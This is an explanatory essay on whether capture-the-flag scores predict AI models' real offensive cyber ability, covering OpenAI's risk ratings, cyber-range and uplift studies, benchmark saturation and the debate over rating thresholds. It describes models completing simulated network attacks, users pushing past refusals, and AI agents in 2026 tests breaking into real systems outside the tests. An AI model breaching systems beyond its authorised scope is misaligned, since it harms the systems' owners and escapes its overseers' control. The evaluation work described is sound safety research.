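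On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had rated GPT-4o Low a little over two years earlier, and had rated its first model at High about seven months earlier.

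## What does a CTF score say about real attacks?

When OpenAI rated deep research Medium for cybersecurity, it warned that CTFs "are not representative of how cyber operations are conducted". A solver faces a single, well-defined task, gets a hint about how to approach it, and knows that the target has a flaw. Failure has little or no consequence. An intruder on a real network has to pick out the few weaknesses that matter, link several of them over a long operation, and get past defences. OpenAI wrote that most individual challenges cover only a small part of one of these demands.

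These differences make a challenge easier than an attack, so they cast more doubt on high scores than on low ones.

Professional security testers make a similar case. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) compares CTFs with penetration tests, in which a client pays specialists to attack its systems, and lists five differences:

- A CTF has one target and an intended route to it, while a tester searches a vast system for anything that is broken.
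- A flag proves success, while a tester has to judge whether an apparent flaw is a real one. Data that looks exposed may be public on purpose.
- CTF programs are small, while a client's code can run to millions of lines.
- A tester has to explain each finding and how serious it is.
- A tester has to stay within agreed limits, because attacking the wrong system can be disastrous.

The last two are duties to a client, which a criminal doesn't have. The second also matters less to a criminal, because a successful break-in needs no further proof. That leaves the size of the search, which people can sometimes reduce. Include Security notes that when AI models find flaws in real software, it is often because someone has narrowed the search until the problem resembles a CTF.

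### Where o3 got stuck

OpenAI's o3 solved 59% of the professional challenges in April 2025, so it is a good test of whether CTF skill carries over to whole attacks. OpenAI (2025) also reported results on two cyber ranges, or simulated networks, in the model's system card.

One range imitated the network of a small online retailer. The model started with access to one machine and had to reach sensitive information in cloud storage. Each step used a known kind of weakness, but the model had to find the weaknesses and work out what order to use them in. The other range had only two machines, and OpenAI considered it closer to a CTF than to a realistic network.

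OpenAI ran each model 30 times on the retailer range and 16 times on the smaller one in each of three setups. It gave the model only the goal in one setup, added a rough plan in another, and provided part of the code needed for the solution in the third. No model solved either range with the goal alone or with the plan. With the partial code, o3 and o4-mini solved both fairly reliably.

So a model could solve most professional CTFs and still fail to complete a simple attack from start to finish. The models had trouble both with choosing a route through the network and with carrying out individual steps. The plan for the retailer range showed them which parts of the network mattered and roughly in what order. They got much further with it, but stalled at one technical step until OpenAI supplied the code. On the smaller range, o4-mini reached every milestone unaided but failed to exploit the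 final flaw. CTFs are meant to measure skill at exploiting flaws, so these results suggest that o3's and o4-mini's CTF scores overstated even that skill.

Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, tested o3 on its own challenges. o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Four challenges are too few to prove much, since a model able to solve half of all such challenges would fail four in a row about 6% of the time. The company found that o3 and o4-mini sometimes planned well, for example by building a copy of the target to experiment on. At other times, it found, they discovered a key piece of information and then ignored it. They also mistook small setbacks for serious failures and changed their whole strategy, whereas GPT-4o tended to persist with a strategy that had failed.

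Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The model averaged 51% on challenges about avoiding detection, compared with 29% on simulated network attacks and 29% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This result fits less well with the view that CTF-trained skills fail once defences are involved, though the three sets of challenges may not have been equally hard.

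### What CTFs do well

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) says CTFs are increasingly used to test AI because they offer controlled environments and objective success criteria. A computer can check a flag, so no expert has to judge each attempt, as one would in a penetration test.

CTFs also allow comparison with people. Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven competitions during 2025, two of them about defending networks. The challenges were new, so Claude could not have seen the answers in training. In the five CTF-style contests, its results varied enormously:

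| Competition | Challenges solved | Place |
|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF, for high-school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 teams |
| Hack The Box, AI against humans | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 teams |
| Airbnb, for technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 teams |
| PlaidCTF | 0 | Not given |
| DEF CON qualifier | 0 | Not given |

Comparing Claude with human teams helps to show how hard a contest is. Claude's zero at PlaidCTF looks less damning given that roughly 70% of teams also solved nothing. At PicoCTF, Claude placed in the top 3% of all teams, or the top 5% of the 6,533 teams that solved anything.

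A final score would not show how much Claude slowed down during Airbnb's contest. It solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but solved only two more in the next two days.

Another argument for CTFs is that gains on them came before gains on harder tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which a model must take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, about a year after o3's strong CTF results, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

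OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, succeeding in 2 of 10 runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version also completed AISI's second range, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 runs. With so few runs, luck could explain the differences between models. Three successes in ten runs would fit a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

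The order of events supports treating CTF scores as an early warning, but it doesn't show how much advance warning they give, because that depends on how hard the later test is. AISI's ranges were also easier than many real targets because the models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

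### Testing people with a model, and the model alone

OpenAI tested GPT-4o alone, but defined its Medium rating by how much a model helps human attackers. Two studies from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, show how much results can differ between testing a model alone and testing how much it helps people.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), commissioned by AISI, measured uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Its randomised trial ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 people, only half of whom could use AI models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial had three attack chains, each a series of questions that led participants towards a complete attack.

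The increase in completion rates with AI was generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. The study was small enough that it could have missed a real effect. With 40 novices in each group and about a third of them finishing, for example, a gap of 20 points could easily be chance.

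The researchers then gave the same challenges to AI agents (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). They used Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. As of April 2026, the agents could solve each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

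The later study used newer models, and the models carried out the attacks themselves instead of advising a person through a chat window. Comparing the two studies can't separate the effects of these changes. It does show that an uplift trial can go out of date within months, and that its result depends on how people are allowed to use the model.

A trial with people measures more than the model's skill, because participants must ask useful questions, understand the answers and act on them. They also have to get past the model's safeguards. Half of those with AI access met refusals, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up messages. An agent that can already complete the attack may do better without a novice carrying out its instructions.

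Testing a weak model without a human user can miss the danger it poses. The model might fail every challenge and still save a skilled attacker hours by explaining code or correcting scripts, and its 0% CTF score would not reflect that help.

The choice of outcome also matters, because counting steps can reveal help that counting completed attacks would miss. *Script Kiddie Uplift* describes a study of 38 novices who made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those with AI-written code got an average of 0.88 steps further than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Aguirre and colleagues likewise found that novices gained most on the first questions of each chain.

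### Saturation

A test becomes saturated when the strongest models solve nearly all of it. Their scores then bunch near 100%, so the test can no longer show which model is better or by how much.

AISI ran into this problem with its narrow tasks, which test separate hacking skills much as CTFs do. Six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six. AISI limited each attempt in these tests to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate how long a task had to be before the models became unreliable. It keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, even though this underestimates what they can do.

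Some human competitions are now saturated too. At the 2025 BSides San Francisco contest, only the winning team came close to solving everything. In 2026, 16 teams solved every challenge, and Include Security says the top ten had fully automated the process. Speed broke the ties, so teams with more agents and better computers had an advantage. Competitions are now less useful as a human baseline for models, because the people competing use AI themselves. At the hardest contests, such as DEF CON and hxp, AI still cannot solve most of the challenges on its own, according to Include Security.

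Test-makers have responded by removing the features that made CTFs unrealistic. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the easy challenges 63% of the time, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. That gap is much wider than it could be on a test where both models scored near 100%.

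AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted route in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* had reported as the best model on The Last Ones, failed Zero Energy every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Success rates on Zero Energy already fail to separate the two Astra models, but a typical success cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

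Zero Energy addresses the objection that the solver always faces a planted flaw, but only partly addresses the one about defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had automated protection but no person or AI responding to the attack, and that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Sperisen and colleagues argue that useful tests now need active defenders, which makes the tests much more expensive and their results dependent on how good the defenders are.

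### Should passing every test be enough?

If tests leave out so much of a real attack, passing them might not prove that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's rule for the High rating reflects this view, since excelling on all three of its tests is necessary but not sufficient. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, disagrees and argues that OpenAI should treat a model that passes every test as High.

OpenAI and Mowshowitz disagree about how to rate a model when the evidence is inconclusive. Under OpenAI's rule, a model could pass every test and remain below High until someone found further evidence of danger. Mowshowitz would give that model the stricter safeguards unless someone found evidence that it didn't need them. OpenAI is right that a perfect score doesn't prove a model could beat a live defender, but a rating has to guide a decision before anyone can be certain. Rating a model too low is the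 worse mistake, because it could put a dangerous tool on sale without adequate safeguards, while rating it too high inconveniences its users.

OpenAI's warning that its scores are lower bounds also supports Mowshowitz's view, and it creates a problem for the other half of the company's rule, that passing all three tests is strictly necessary for High. If a test can understate a model's skill, a model could fail one of the three and still be capable enough for High.

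OpenAI's later decisions were more cautious, starting with its precautionary High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex. In August 2026, OpenAI said that early results for GPT-6 Astra were so strong that it could not rule out the Critical level. It confirmed that rating in September, using expert assessments as well as automated benchmarks.

### Did GPT-4o's Low rating hold?

Real misuse would be the most direct check on a rating, but companies can count only the misuse they detect. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had banned a user with limited coding ability who was developing malware with Claude. The case shows that a model can help an unskilled person without carrying out an attack itself. It involved a different company's model, so it can't confirm or refute GPT-4o's rating. During tests in 2026, AI agents broke into real systems that weren't part of the tests, but those agents were far more capable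 than GPT-4o.

Later tests of GPT-4o itself are more relevant. When OpenAI ran it on the two ranges built for o3, it solved neither range, either unaided or with a rough plan. OpenAI doesn't list it among the models that succeeded when given solution code, even on the smaller range, where o1 and o3-mini did. AISI ran GPT-4o ten times on The Last Ones, with a tenth of the token budget it gave the newest models, and GPT-4o never completed the attack.

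These failures support OpenAI's judgement that GPT-4o could not carry out a serious attack by itself. None of these tests included human attackers, so they could not show whether GPT-4o should be rated Low or Medium.
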